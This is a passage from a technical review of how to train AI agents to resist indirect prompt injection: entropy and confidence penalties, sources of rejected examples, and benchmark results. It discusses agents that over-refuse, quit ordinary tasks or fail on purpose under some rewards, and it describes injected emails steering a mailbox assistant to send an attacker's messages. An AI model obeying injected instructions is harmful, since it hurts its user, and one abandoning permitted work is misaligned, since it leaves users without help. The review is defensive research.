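$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\epsilon)\log p_y - \frac{\epsilon}{V}\sum_k \log p_k$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and four options, label smoothing sets a target of 0.925 for the good option and 0.025 for each of the others. Pereyra and colleagues show that label smoothing and the confidence penalty both pull the model towards the uniform distribution $u$, but measure the distance in opposite directions. The confidence penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p\,\|\,u)$. Label smoothing uses $D(u\,\|\,p)$, which goes to infinity as the probability of any option goes to zero, so it discourages the model from ruling out any option completely, including a rejected one.

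The confidence penalty can also work against the suppression of rejected outputs. Unlikelihood training pushes a rejected token's logit down with strength $p$, while the penalty's entropy term pushes it up with strength $\beta p(-\log p - H)$. With $\beta=1$ and an entropy of 0.17, the upward push is stronger when the token's probability is below 0.31. With $\beta=0.1$, it is stronger only below about 0.00004. Combining the two methods at equal weight could therefore easily undo the suppression.

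In reinforcement learning, where a model tries outputs and receives rewards for them, the same idea appears as an entropy bonus. Training maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha H(p)$$

For a single choice among fixed options, this sum is largest when $p_i \propto e^{r_i/\alpha}$. If a summary earns a reward of 1 and a harmful call earns 0, then with $\alpha=0.5$ the optimal model still makes the harmful call about 0.14 times ($e^{-2}$) as often as it writes the summary. With $\alpha=0.1$, the ratio is about 0.00005.

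The entropy bonus is meant to make the model explore. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) explains that without it, training can over-reinforce the best output it has sampled and never find a better one. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of agent training, likewise associates high entropy with broader search and a rapid fall in entropy with overly deterministic behaviour. The bonus does not always work, even for this purpose. *On Entropy Control* cites a finding that the size of the bonus made no difference to accuracy in some mathematics tasks, and proposes computing entropy over a reduced set of tokens.

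### Why a flatter distribution is not a safer one

The simplest way to flatten a distribution is to raise the temperature $T$, the number that divides every logit before the softmax. This involves no training, but it shows what uniform flattening does. Each probability $p_i$ becomes proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. In the example above, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces 0.97 with $\sqrt{0.97}=0.985$ and each 0.01 with $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$. After rescaling to sum to 1, the safe action has a probability of 0.77 and each unsafe action has 0.078.

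The table compares this agent with the mailbox assistant from the earlier four-action example, two of whose actions were unsafe.

| Agent | Unsafe at $T=1$ | Unsafe at $T=2$ | Unsafe as $T\to\infty$ | Greedy choice at any $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe agent | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.75 | Safe |
| Assistant after the injected email | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Unsafe |

Flattening moves an agent's chance of acting unsafely towards the share of available options that are unsafe. It makes a mostly safe agent more dangerous and a mostly unsafe one somewhat less dangerous, but neither ends up safe. Errors also accumulate over a run. If the mostly safe agent faced the same choice ten times, flattening would raise its chance of at least one unsafe action from 26% to 93%.

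Raising the temperature has no effect under greedy decoding, because dividing all logits by the same number keeps their order. Training with an entropy penalty also keeps the order if each logit can change independently, because once two options have equal probability, the penalty changes their logits equally and neither can overtake the other. In a real model, the logits depend on shared weights, so their order can change, but the penalty does not favour safer options.

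So a developer who wants to make an agent safer by lowering its confidence has to target particular tokens or situations. For the mailbox assistant, the natural target is the token that opens a `send_email` call when the request to send came from an email and not from the user. The assistant could then still send the messages its user asks for. But someone would have to identify those situations in the training data, which makes the method very similar to marking the call as a rejected output.

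### Penalising confident mistakes

A more selective approach leaves confident correct outputs alone and penalises confident errors. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, do this in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They look at the numbers that a model has computed itself, ignoring those it copied from the question, and measure the entropy of the model's distribution at each one. The highest of these entropies, $H_{\max}$, belongs to the step where the model was least certain. They then add a term to the reward for a right or wrong answer:

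$$r_{\text{conf}} = \begin{cases} +\alpha\, e^{-H_{\max}} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\beta\, e^{-H_{\max}} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

With $\beta=1$, the penalty for a wrong solution is 0.90 if its least certain step had an entropy of 0.1, but only 0.14 if that step had an entropy of 2.

The full method also includes an earlier stage of fine-tuning on solutions that describe the reasoning without numbers. Compared with a standard pipeline, it reduced the share of wrong answers with confidence $e^{-H_{\max}}$ above 0.5 from 24.43% to 15.34% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 12.33% to 10.37% on Qwen2.5-7B. Confidence in correct answers increased. On Llama, the share above 0.5 rose from 20.12% to 32.11%. The standard pipeline differs in both stages, so the new reward may explain only part of these changes.

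Wang and Zhang did isolate the reward's effect on accuracy. It raised average accuracy over six test sets by between 0.87 and 2.19 points on the four models they trained. When they replaced $H_{\max}$ with the average or the lowest entropy, three of the four models did slightly worse than with no confidence term. These losses were about half a point or less, so they are weak evidence of harm, but they suggest that a confidence reward helps only if it uses the right measure of entropy.

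For agents, the closest work is on calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that tools can make calibration better or worse. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in three settings: without tools, with prompting to use tools, and after reinforcement learning on tool use. They then compared its stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 0.879 without tools to 0.948 after training with a search tool. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 0.971 to 0.890 after training with a code interpreter.

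Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not, and the agent takes the fact that it searched as a reason to be confident. A mailbox is more like a search engine in this respect, because the assistant gets no error message when an email's contents are untrustworthy.

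They then trained search agents to state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with each answer. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, one of their rewards is based on the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

$$R_{\text{Brier}} = c - \lambda(q-c)^2$$

Their own reward, which they call margin-separated, is

$$R_{\text{MSCR}} = c\,\big[1+\beta_1(1-(1-q)^2)\big] - (1-c)\,\beta_2 q^2$$

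With $\lambda=1$, the Brier reward is zero for any answer given with zero confidence, whether the answer is correct ($1-1=0$) or wrong. An agent therefore has little incentive to try a hard question rather than fail deliberately and report zero confidence. If it has a 30% chance of answering correctly, tries, and honestly states a confidence of 0.3, its expected reward is 0.09, barely more than the zero it gets for a deliberate failure. The expected reward for trying is 0.23 with $\lambda=1/3$, and 0.39 with the margin-separated reward if both of its weights are 1.

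The results for Qwen2.5-3B on one set of factual questions fit this arithmetic. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training reward | Expected reward for an honest try at 30% | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score |
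|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.30 | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Same model, confidence rescaled with $T=1.5$ | 0.30 | 43.1% | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Brier, $\lambda=1$ | 0.09 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Brier, $\lambda=1/3$ | 0.23 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated | 0.39 | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The Brier reward with $\lambda=1$ produced by far the best calibration but halved accuracy. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose on these questions but fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on an unfamiliar set. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) similarly describes a model that stopped offering educated guesses when trained with a Brier-type reward. An agent trained this way could appear safe only because it does nothing.

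Rescaling the confidence with a fixed temperature had little effect on the calibration error and none on accuracy or ranking. The margin-separated reward improved the ranking, so the model's confidence better separated its good answers from its bad ones. But Xuan and colleagues tested short factual questions and mathematics, where the worst outcome is a wrong answer, and did not measure unsafe actions.

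### Asking or stopping when unsure

An agent with well-calibrated confidence could use it to decide when to act. Suppose the right action is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one is worth $-9$, and asking first is worth 0. If the agent has probability $p$ of being right, acting has an expected value of $p-9(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.9. The agent should act above that threshold and ask below it. The threshold is higher when a mistake would do more harm.

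The rule depends on an accurate confidence estimate. The search agent that Xuan and colleagues trained on correctness alone stated an average confidence of 0.948 in its wrong answers, so a threshold of 0.9 would have let many of them through. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) similarly concludes that a model cannot reliably use its stated confidence to decide when to abandon faulty reasoning, and that intervening from outside also produces false alarms.

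Simply telling an agent to stop when in doubt can still help. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model simulates the tools. In each scenario, the user makes a harmless request but leaves out something important. In the paper's opening example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access, and the agent may let in the wrong person unless it asks which Alice Smith the user means.

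The researchers compared the standard prompt with two others. In one, they only mentioned that the agent could quit. In the other, the strict prompt, they required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The table shows some of the results for the standard and strict prompts.

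| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Runs in which the agent quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.89 → 1.32 | 1.07 → 0.94 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 1% |

Across all 12 models, the strict prompt raised safety by 0.39 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The mild prompt raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that the option of quitting alone does not overcome.

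The average slightly understates how much helpfulness was lost in the models whose safety improved most. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open-weight ones gained about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful. Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of its runs with almost no loss of helpfulness. The researchers suggest this is because agents mostly quit tasks they would have got wrong anyway, which is plausible because helpfulness was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. But every scenario was designed to be risky, so the study doesn't show how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon an ordinary task. That could happen often, since a strict reading of "cannot rule out negative consequences" would cover almost any email.

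The study shows that stopping more often can make some agents safer. It involved no training, however, and did not test whether a penalty on confidence would make agents stop more often. It also does not isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the strict prompt tells the agent to watch for possible harm as well as missing information.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents to stop without using confidence as the training signal. A judge model compares whole runs and can, for instance, rank an early refusal above a run in which the agent starts an unsafe task and aborts late. The rest of the reward depends on the output's format and length. An agent trained this way could learn caution while remaining as confident as before in each token it writes.

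Injected instructions pose a further problem for any rule based on uncertainty. A missing surname gives an agent a reason to be unsure, but an agent that mistakes an attacker's instruction for its user's may not be unsure at all. A confidence threshold would then let the harmful call through.

### What happens to entropy at risky steps

Few studies measure an agent's entropy during unsafe runs. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) do so in *ToolSafe*, which covers their work on a guard model, a separate language model that checks each proposed tool call before it runs. When the guard finds a call unsafe, it gives the agent a short analysis and lets it try again. Without the guard, the entropy of an agent running on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell steadily over the run, which the team interprets as growing overconfidence in potentially harmful actions. With the guard, entropy rose at the risky steps,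 after the agent received the feedback.

The system as a whole worked well. The table shows the same model's results on AgentDojo and on the indirect injections in ASB, another agent security benchmark.

| Setting | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo utility | ASB attack success | ASB utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 17.6% | 42.6% | 86.5% | 52.3% |
| Guard stops the run | 1.1% | 36.5% | 6.5% | 50.0% |
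| Guard gives feedback | 1.8% | 42.7% | 7.0% | 58.1% |

Mou and colleagues argue that the feedback keeps the agent uncertain in dangerous situations and so encourages it to look for a safer way to finish the task. Their figures don't establish that the added uncertainty makes the agent safer. The guard inserts new text that contradicts the agent's plan, which would probably raise entropy even if the improvement came entirely from the information in that text. Text may also become more predictable as any run goes on, whether or not the run is harmful.

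Another of their experiments suggests that the information in the guard's feedback, rather than the agent's lower confidence, makes the agent safer. When the guard passed on only its safety rating, without the analysis, attack success on ASB rose from 7.0% to 26.0% and utility fell from 58.1% to 52.5%. Separating the two explanations would require raising the agent's entropy at the same steps without giving it any information. The agent's weights stay the same throughout, so neither the guard's feedback nor the guard's training applies a confidence loss to the agent.

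The guard model results suggest that high confidence can help, depending on where in the output it occurs. Specialised guard models had much lower entropy than general-purpose models. The guard that Mou and colleagues trained was confident mainly at the token that states its verdict, and its entropy was higher during the reasoning before that. Another guard, ShieldAgent, had low entropy throughout its output and detected unsafe calls less accurately on all three of their test sets.

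### When confidence is what keeps a model safe

A chat model refuses a harmful request by choosing particular words, and its safety can depend on choosing them confidently. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified such words by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the base model it was trained from. They had the safety-trained model answer harmful questions, computed the probability each model gave to every token along the way, and picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised the most. The list includes "I", "cannot" and "but".

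They then changed the logits of these 50 tokens directly in the base model as it answered harmful requests, and repeated the test with 50 random tokens.

| Change to the logits | Attack success, safety tokens | Attack success, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raised by 5 | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Blocked completely | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Raising a logit by 5 multiplies a token's odds by about 148, which is a drastic intervention. The test also used only harmful requests, so a model that could no longer answer anything properly might have scored just as well. Still, the contrast with random tokens shows that these particular words matter.

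When the researchers fine-tuned the safety-trained model on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, its confidence in the same tokens and its safety both fell. The harmful examples could have caused both declines, so this is only a correlation. But together with the direct intervention, it makes uniform dampening look risky. A confidence penalty applied at every token would also lower the probability of "cannot" wherever the model already refuses with high confidence.

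Wang and colleagues used the finding to protect models during fine-tuning. They added a loss that keeps the model's distribution over the 50 safety tokens close to that of a frozen, safety-trained reference model, and leaves the other tokens largely free. They tested it by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. After plain fine-tuning, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, was 95.0%. Constraining the whole vocabulary reduced it to 73.0%, and constraining only the safety tokens reduced it to 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most important safety tokens reduced it further, to 51.5%.

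Choosing the right tokens helped, but the largest improvement came from correcting the reference model, which becomes less likely to refuse once the start of a harmful answer is in its context. The researchers therefore mixed in the model's predictions made without the user's request, and attack success fell to 10.5%. Their final version, which fades this correction out later in the response, had a rate of 13.5% on HarmBench but did better on another test. Accuracy at classifying news was 89.1%, compared with 89.9% with plain fine-tuning.

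*Safety Instincts* (2025) goes further and trains chat models to become more confident. It uses the fact that safety-trained models tend to refuse with low entropy and produce harmful responses with high entropy. Without needing labels for safe and unsafe responses, the method samples several responses to each prompt and uses each one's negative average entropy as its reward, so the model learns to favour the responses it was already most sure of.

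The method depends on the confident response being the safe one. That may hold for a chat model facing an openly harmful request, but measurements by Mou and colleagues suggest that it can fail for an agent, whose entropy fell as it went ahead with potentially harmful calls. Rewarding low entropy there could strengthen the calls a developer wants to prevent, while penalising low entropy everywhere could weaken the agent's refusals. An agent needs to be less sure of calls requested in an email but stay sure when refusing a user's harmful request, and entropy alone does not distinguish between the two.

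## Where do the rejected examples come from, and does the source matter?

Unlike an entropy penalty, penalised training needs examples of the outputs to avoid. Developers write them by hand, use rules to alter good outputs, or collect them from other models or from the agent's own mistakes. The source matters because the penalty most directly affects the examples it is applied to, which the agent may never have been likely to produce.

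### Written and altered mistakes

Templates are the easiest source of rejected examples. For the mailbox assistant, a developer might write the rejected sentence "Sure, I'll send that message now" and the preferred sentence "I'll ignore the request in this email", and attach the pair to hundreds of injected emails. But the assistant's actual mistake is a tool call in a fixed format. If the model gives each token of a 20-token template a probability of 0.2, it would write the whole sentence about once in $10^{14}$ attempts. DPO's loss still falls, because it depends only on the ratios of the model's probabilities to the reference model's. The harmful call becomes less likely only if training against the sentence generalises to the call.

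A developer can make rejected examples by altering good turns according to a rule, which keeps the mistakes in the right format. *When2Call* (2025), on when a model should use tools, starts from a correct call and removes a required parameter, changes an argument to a wrong value or drops one of several calls. For the mailbox assistant, a rule could replace a colleague's address with a stranger's. The developer knows what is wrong with each example, but has to think of each kind of mistake in advance. The correct and altered calls are also nearly identical, which raises the risk of likelihood displacement. In half of the *When2Call* pairs, the two responses are instead of different kinds, such as a tool call rejected in favour of a question.

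*SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), which covers models that take images and text, combines rules with sampling. It first uses prompts to produce 3,000 flawed examples covering five types of error, such as leaving out a tool call that a safe answer needs. It then trains a separate model to make such errors and uses that model's samples to build a set of 18,654 pairs. This is meant to produce errors that resemble the target model's own output.

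### Other models' mistakes

A developer can also use the mistakes that weaker models make naturally. Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) built about 4.5 million pairs this way in *TOUMAII*. They gave six small models a conversation up to just before a known good tool call and kept the responses that differed from that call as rejected outputs. In one example, the user wants the price of Bitcoin. The reference call gives the currency as "usd", but Gemma-4-E2B writes "USD", which would fail on a case-sensitive service.

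The errors are realistic, but some rejected calls may be valid alternatives, because the team compared each response with the reference without running it. Filtering removed more than half of the 9.65 million candidates. When the team trained a three-billion-parameter model on samples of the data, its accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.6% on one set of function-calling tests and fell from 87.0% to 86.8% on another.

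The preferred output in the dataset is always a tool call, so none of its examples have "make no call" as the right response. This gap matters more for safety than for accuracy. Pötzsch and colleagues report that their trained models favour making calls over abstaining.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, tested whether it matters whose mistakes an agent learns from. They evaluated an eight-billion-parameter agent on 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires several steps of reasoning and tool use. They kept the decision points the same and changed only the source of the two actions. The stronger model in the comparison was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

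| Preferred action from | Rejected action from | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | 42.7% |
| Stronger model | Stronger model | 46.6% |
| Stronger model | Agent | 49.5% |

Using the agent's own failures as rejected examples, instead of the stronger model's, raised the score by 2.9 points, or about three questions. The effect is small, and the experiment measured ability, not safety. The source of the preferred action made a bigger difference, and taking it from the stronger model helped.

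In safety training for chat models, a stronger model's answers had the opposite effect. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models on response pairs for 10,000 safety prompts. Jailbreaks succeeded least often when the model in training wrote both responses and a reward model ranked them. Results were worst when GPT-4o or another stronger model wrote the preferred response, even though the model in training still wrote the rejected one. In a parallel experiment with general prompts, all the sources worked about equally well.

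With GPT-4o's responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could easily tell preferred from rejected responses. Wang and colleagues infer that the models had learned to recognise superficial features of style rather than what made an answer safe. The two results may be compatible, because a tool call leaves less room for style than a chat answer, and Li and colleagues kept a stronger model's action only if the agent could finish the task from there. But neither study tested these explanations. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also compares human-written refusals with refusals that its own model produced under a special system prompt, and adopts the model's own.

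A model can produce both the rejected and the preferred output in an injection pair by answering the same request with and without the attack. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a LLaMA model writes a consensus statement from several people's opinions. The researchers then replace one opinion with an injection and have the model write a second statement. The second statement becomes the rejected output and the first the preferred output. A developer could do the same with the mailbox assistant by having it summarise an email with and without the planted request. They would need to discard cases where the model ignored the planted request, because training would otherwise penalise a good summary.

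### How much of a failed run to reject

An agent's own failed run usually has several steps, and most of them may be fine. Suppose the mailbox assistant lists the emails, opens both and then sends the attacker's message. Rejecting the whole run with unlikelihood training or NPO also makes the assistant less likely to list and open emails, which the user wanted. With DPO, the early steps add the same amount to both sides of the margin and cancel if the preferred run starts with exactly the same text, but separately sampled runs rarely match word for word.

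Kovalenko and Redchych note that earlier work on agents mostly used whole runs as rejected examples. Li and colleagues compared this approach with step-level methods on the same agent, which initially scored 35.9% on the GAIA questions. DPO on whole runs raised the score to 38.9%, as did DPO on every step, guided by a judge model's scores. Their own method, which uses only selected steps, reached 49.5%. By the third round of repeated training, the whole-run method had pushed accuracy on the easiest questions below its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to penalising the correct steps in failed runs.

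The method identifies which steps caused a failure by trying alternatives. At each step of a failed run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five other actions, and a judge scores them and the original from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the original scores low (the cutoff is 0.45) and an alternative scores above 0.65. The agent then continues by itself from the alternative, and the two actions become a training pair only if it completes the task. Without this last check, the method produced 4,126 pairs instead of 671, but accuracy was 43.6% instead of 49.5%.

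Comparing existing runs takes fewer resources. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) looks for the turn where a failed run diverges from a successful run on the same customer-service task. A program matches the two runs by what the agent knows and is trying to do at that point. If it finds no match, it compares the messages in order. It also discards a pair if the benchmark's annotations show that the supposedly wrong action was right.

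This produced only 161 pairs, and DPO on them raised the average reward from 0.338 to 0.355 on the same tasks the runs came from. In Tang's first version, the training prompts lacked the planning instructions the agent received in use, and the agent's performance fell. There is also weak evidence that displacement harms agents. Across 16 training configurations, performance improved where the preferred actions remained more likely than under the reference model. Where they became less likely, the model lost earlier abilities, even though the gap between preferred and rejected actions was larger.

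If a checker judges every step as it happens, nobody has to search for the bad step. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a web agent that receives a pass or fail for each step. In one failure, the agent sets a priority field to "Low" when the goal specified "High". The training pair consists of this action and a passing action from another attempt that reached the same page.

The narrowest choice is to reject only the wrong tokens, such as the attacker's address in a `send_email` call. This assumes the mistake is in those tokens and not in an earlier decision.

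### When only the last step did harm

An earlier decision can make the harmful step almost inevitable. Suppose the mailbox assistant reads the second email, writes in its reasoning that it will "handle both requests", and calls `send_email` in the next step. The call causes all the harm, but the agent made its mistake one step earlier, when it planned to handle both requests. Training that penalises only the call leaves that plan as likely as before and relies on the agent to abandon it before making the call.

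Work on mathematics has a similar problem, since a wrong solution can begin with many correct lines. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes Step-DPO, which keeps the correct lines as shared context and rejects the first wrong one. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents that get stuck repeating themselves. It treats the step that led into the loop as the error, rather than the repeated steps.

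The replacement test that Li and colleagues use could also locate the cause of harm, but the replacement would have to let the agent finish the summary as well as prevent the harm. If the test checked only whether the attacker's message still went out, refusing to open the second email would pass, and the agent would learn not to read email.

### Templates against the agent's own runs

In 2026, an independent researcher used indirect prompt injections to compare templates with on-policy pairs, which consist of outputs sampled from the model being trained. The work is unreviewed and the test set is small, but it compares the two sources directly.

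Each test prompt combined a harmless task with content containing an injection. An attack counted as successful if the model's next step was to call the attacker's tool. A program checked this without a judge model. Every other response, including doing nothing, counted as resistance.

Before training, Llama 3.1-8B resisted the attacks in 20 of 90 prompts (22.2%). DPO on pairs of canned sentences raised this to 23 (25.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The researcher then sampled the model's own responses to injected prompts, marking those that resisted as preferred and those that called the attacker's tool as rejected. Training on these responses with the same DPO settings raised resistance to 76 of 90 (84.4%).

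The training and test prompts had no tools in common, so the improvement did not come only from memorising tool names. On a separate set with different attack techniques and tools, resistance rose by 37.5 points to 52.1%. Much of the gain carried over, but nearly half of those attacks still worked.

Llama also kept attempting tasks after training. In 73 of the 90 attacked runs, it called the tool that the user's task needed. It refused in text in 3 runs and followed the attacker in 14. When the researcher removed the injections from 89 prompts, the model acted on all 89, as it had before training. These checks don't show whether it completed the tasks correctly.

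Mistral-Nemo had a similar gain of about 82 points, but it had almost stopped using tools, which the test counted as resistance. Its tool calls on the 89 clean prompts fell from 65 to 1. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a related ambiguity in injection benchmarks. A model can avoid executing an injected instruction by processing it as data or by suppressing the text, and both look secure.

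The pairs may explain the collapse. The rejected output is always a tool call, so if most of a model's resisting responses contain no call, the easiest way to separate them from the rejected outputs is to make every tool call less likely. Adding clean prompts where a tool call is the preferred output would work against this, as a retain term does.

Plain DPO had little effect on Qwen's behaviour in the test, even though the trained model ranked the preferred output above the rejected one in nearly 90% of the training pairs. The researcher suspected likelihood displacement and added a likelihood term. This made the preferred outputs more likely, but resistance changed by only +5.6 points on one test set and −6.2 on the other, and neither change was statistically significant. Displacement alone therefore does not explain why training had so little effect.

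Even for Llama, the comparison does not isolate the effect of using the model's own outputs. The templates were canned sentences, while the on-policy pairs contained real tool calls in the format the test measured. The preferred outputs also changed. Tool calls from another model in the same format might have worked almost as well, but the experiment did not test this. The results better support the claim that rejected examples should look like the mistakes an agent actually makes than the claim that they must come from the agent itself.

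### Repairing the agent's own failures

A failed run shows what went wrong but not what the agent should have done. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, have the agent write the correction itself. Their method, FATE, first runs the agent on a set of development tasks. A verifier scores each run from 0 to 1 on security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusals and valid use of tools, and a run that falls short on any of the four counts as a failure. On AgentDojo, a program computes these scores from what happened in the test environment.

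In one example, a user wants a flight's arrival time added to a travel note. The email with the time also contains an instruction to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to do so. The verifier gives this run 0 for security, 0.25 for usefulness and 1 for avoiding needless refusal. The agent then receives the task, its failed run and the scores, and writes eight corrected runs. In the run the method selects, the agent takes the arrival time from the email, updates the note and sends nothing.

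The agent's corrections are often bad, so the verifier checks them too. For executable tasks, it resets the environment, runs each correction and scores the result. The method first discards corrections that fall below minimum scores for usefulness, needless refusal and tool use, which removes those that are safe only because they abandon the task. It then drops any correction that is no better than another on any of the four scores and worse on at least one, and chooses among the rest by weighted score.

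Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on the selected repairs. Reinforcement learning follows, with an objective called Pareto-Front Policy Optimization (PFPO). The model writes eight new repairs for a failure, and each receives an advantage equal to its score minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j$$

If the average is 0.5, training makes a repair that scored 0.8 more likely and one that scored 0.2 less likely. Low-scoring repairs therefore act as rejected outputs, but the original failed run does not, because it appears only in the prompt. PFPO also limits the size of each update and penalises movement away from a frozen reference model. The cycle then repeats with the updated agent, which makes different mistakes.

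After two rounds, attack success on held-out AgentDojo tasks fell by 24 to 27 points for each of five open-weight models from different developers. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with different training data. The last column comes from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents.

| Training | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
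| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the failed runs | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| Own repairs, unfiltered | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Own repairs, chosen for security only | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Repairs by a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| FATE without PFPO | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% |
| Full FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

The agent's own repairs worked slightly better than a stronger model's, with attack success 2.8 points lower and task completion 4.8 points higher. Filtering the repairs mattered more than their source. Selecting them for security alone gave almost the same attack success as the full method, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Most of the improvement came from imitating good repairs. Without PFPO, attack success still fell by 24.0 of the 27.2 points, so the penalty on low-scoring repairs can account for only a small part of the drop. The agent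 also completed more harmless tasks when there were no attacks, 83.6% instead of 74.2%.

FATE reduced attack success by 33.5% relative to the untrained model, although the abstract describes this as a reduction compared with strong baselines. With FATE, 54.0% of attacks still succeeded, against 55.2% with the best runtime defence in the comparison, a filter that restricts the available tools. FATE did complete more of the users' tasks than the filter.

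Yin and colleagues also tested whether the trained Qwen3-8B could recognise unsafe behaviour in other agents' runs, using ATBench, a benchmark not used in training. The model classified 77.8% of the runs correctly, against 76.4% for Gemini-3-Flash, the best of the other models. The comparison leaves out the untrained Qwen3-8B, so it doesn't show how much FATE contributed.

The method also depends heavily on its verifier. AgentDojo can check whether a planted instruction succeeded because its designers wrote both the instruction and the test for it. A real mailbox has no such test. Any harmful repair the verifier misses becomes an example for the agent to imitate.

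## How far does it stop agents from obeying injected instructions?

Models can be trained to resist injected instructions without a verifier, because the developer plants the instructions in the training data and so knows which output obeys them and which serves the user. Models trained on pairs of these outputs resist nearly all fixed attacks, whose wording does not depend on the defence. They do much worse against adaptive attacks, which the attacker optimises against the defended model. The strongest adaptive attacks have succeeded in up to 96% of cases. Two methods from 2026 cut the success rate of strong adaptive attacks to about 9–13%, although the research group that developed the methods also ran the tests.

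### Pairs without human labels

Chen and colleagues trained SecAlign, their 2024 defence, on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs made from a public dataset of instructions and good responses. One example in the dataset asks for a Python function, and its data reads "Determine whether a number is prime". A program picks a second example at random, such as the question "Do dinosaurs exist?", and adds it to the end of the first example's data. The preferred output is the Python function from the dataset, and the rejected output is the dataset's answer to the dinosaur question. DPO then trains the model to make the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one.

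The team compared SecAlign with StruQ, an earlier defence that uses supervised fine-tuning on injected inputs with only the preferred outputs. On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the rejected outputs to about −140. SecAlign lowered it to about −300 and left the preferred outputs about as likely as before, so likelihood displacement was not a problem. The table shows how often the strongest of three adaptive attacks, which the team optimised against the defended models, succeeded on 208 test inputs.

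| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

Fixed attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. The paper's abstract reports success rates below 10% for "various prompt injections", but the main text reports only that the optimised attacks "mainly" stayed below that level. The comparison with StruQ is good evidence that training on rejected outputs can help beyond training on good examples alone, although DPO also uses a reference model and different training settings. But these tests involved no tools and mostly checked only the first word of the response.

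### From text to tools

The same lead author and a partly different team scaled up the recipe in *Meta-SecAlign* and found that the original version made agents far less useful. After SecAlign training, Llama-3.3-70B allowed no successful attacks on AgentDojo, mainly because it did almost nothing. When there was no attack, it completed only 6.2% of users' tasks, down from 59.8%.

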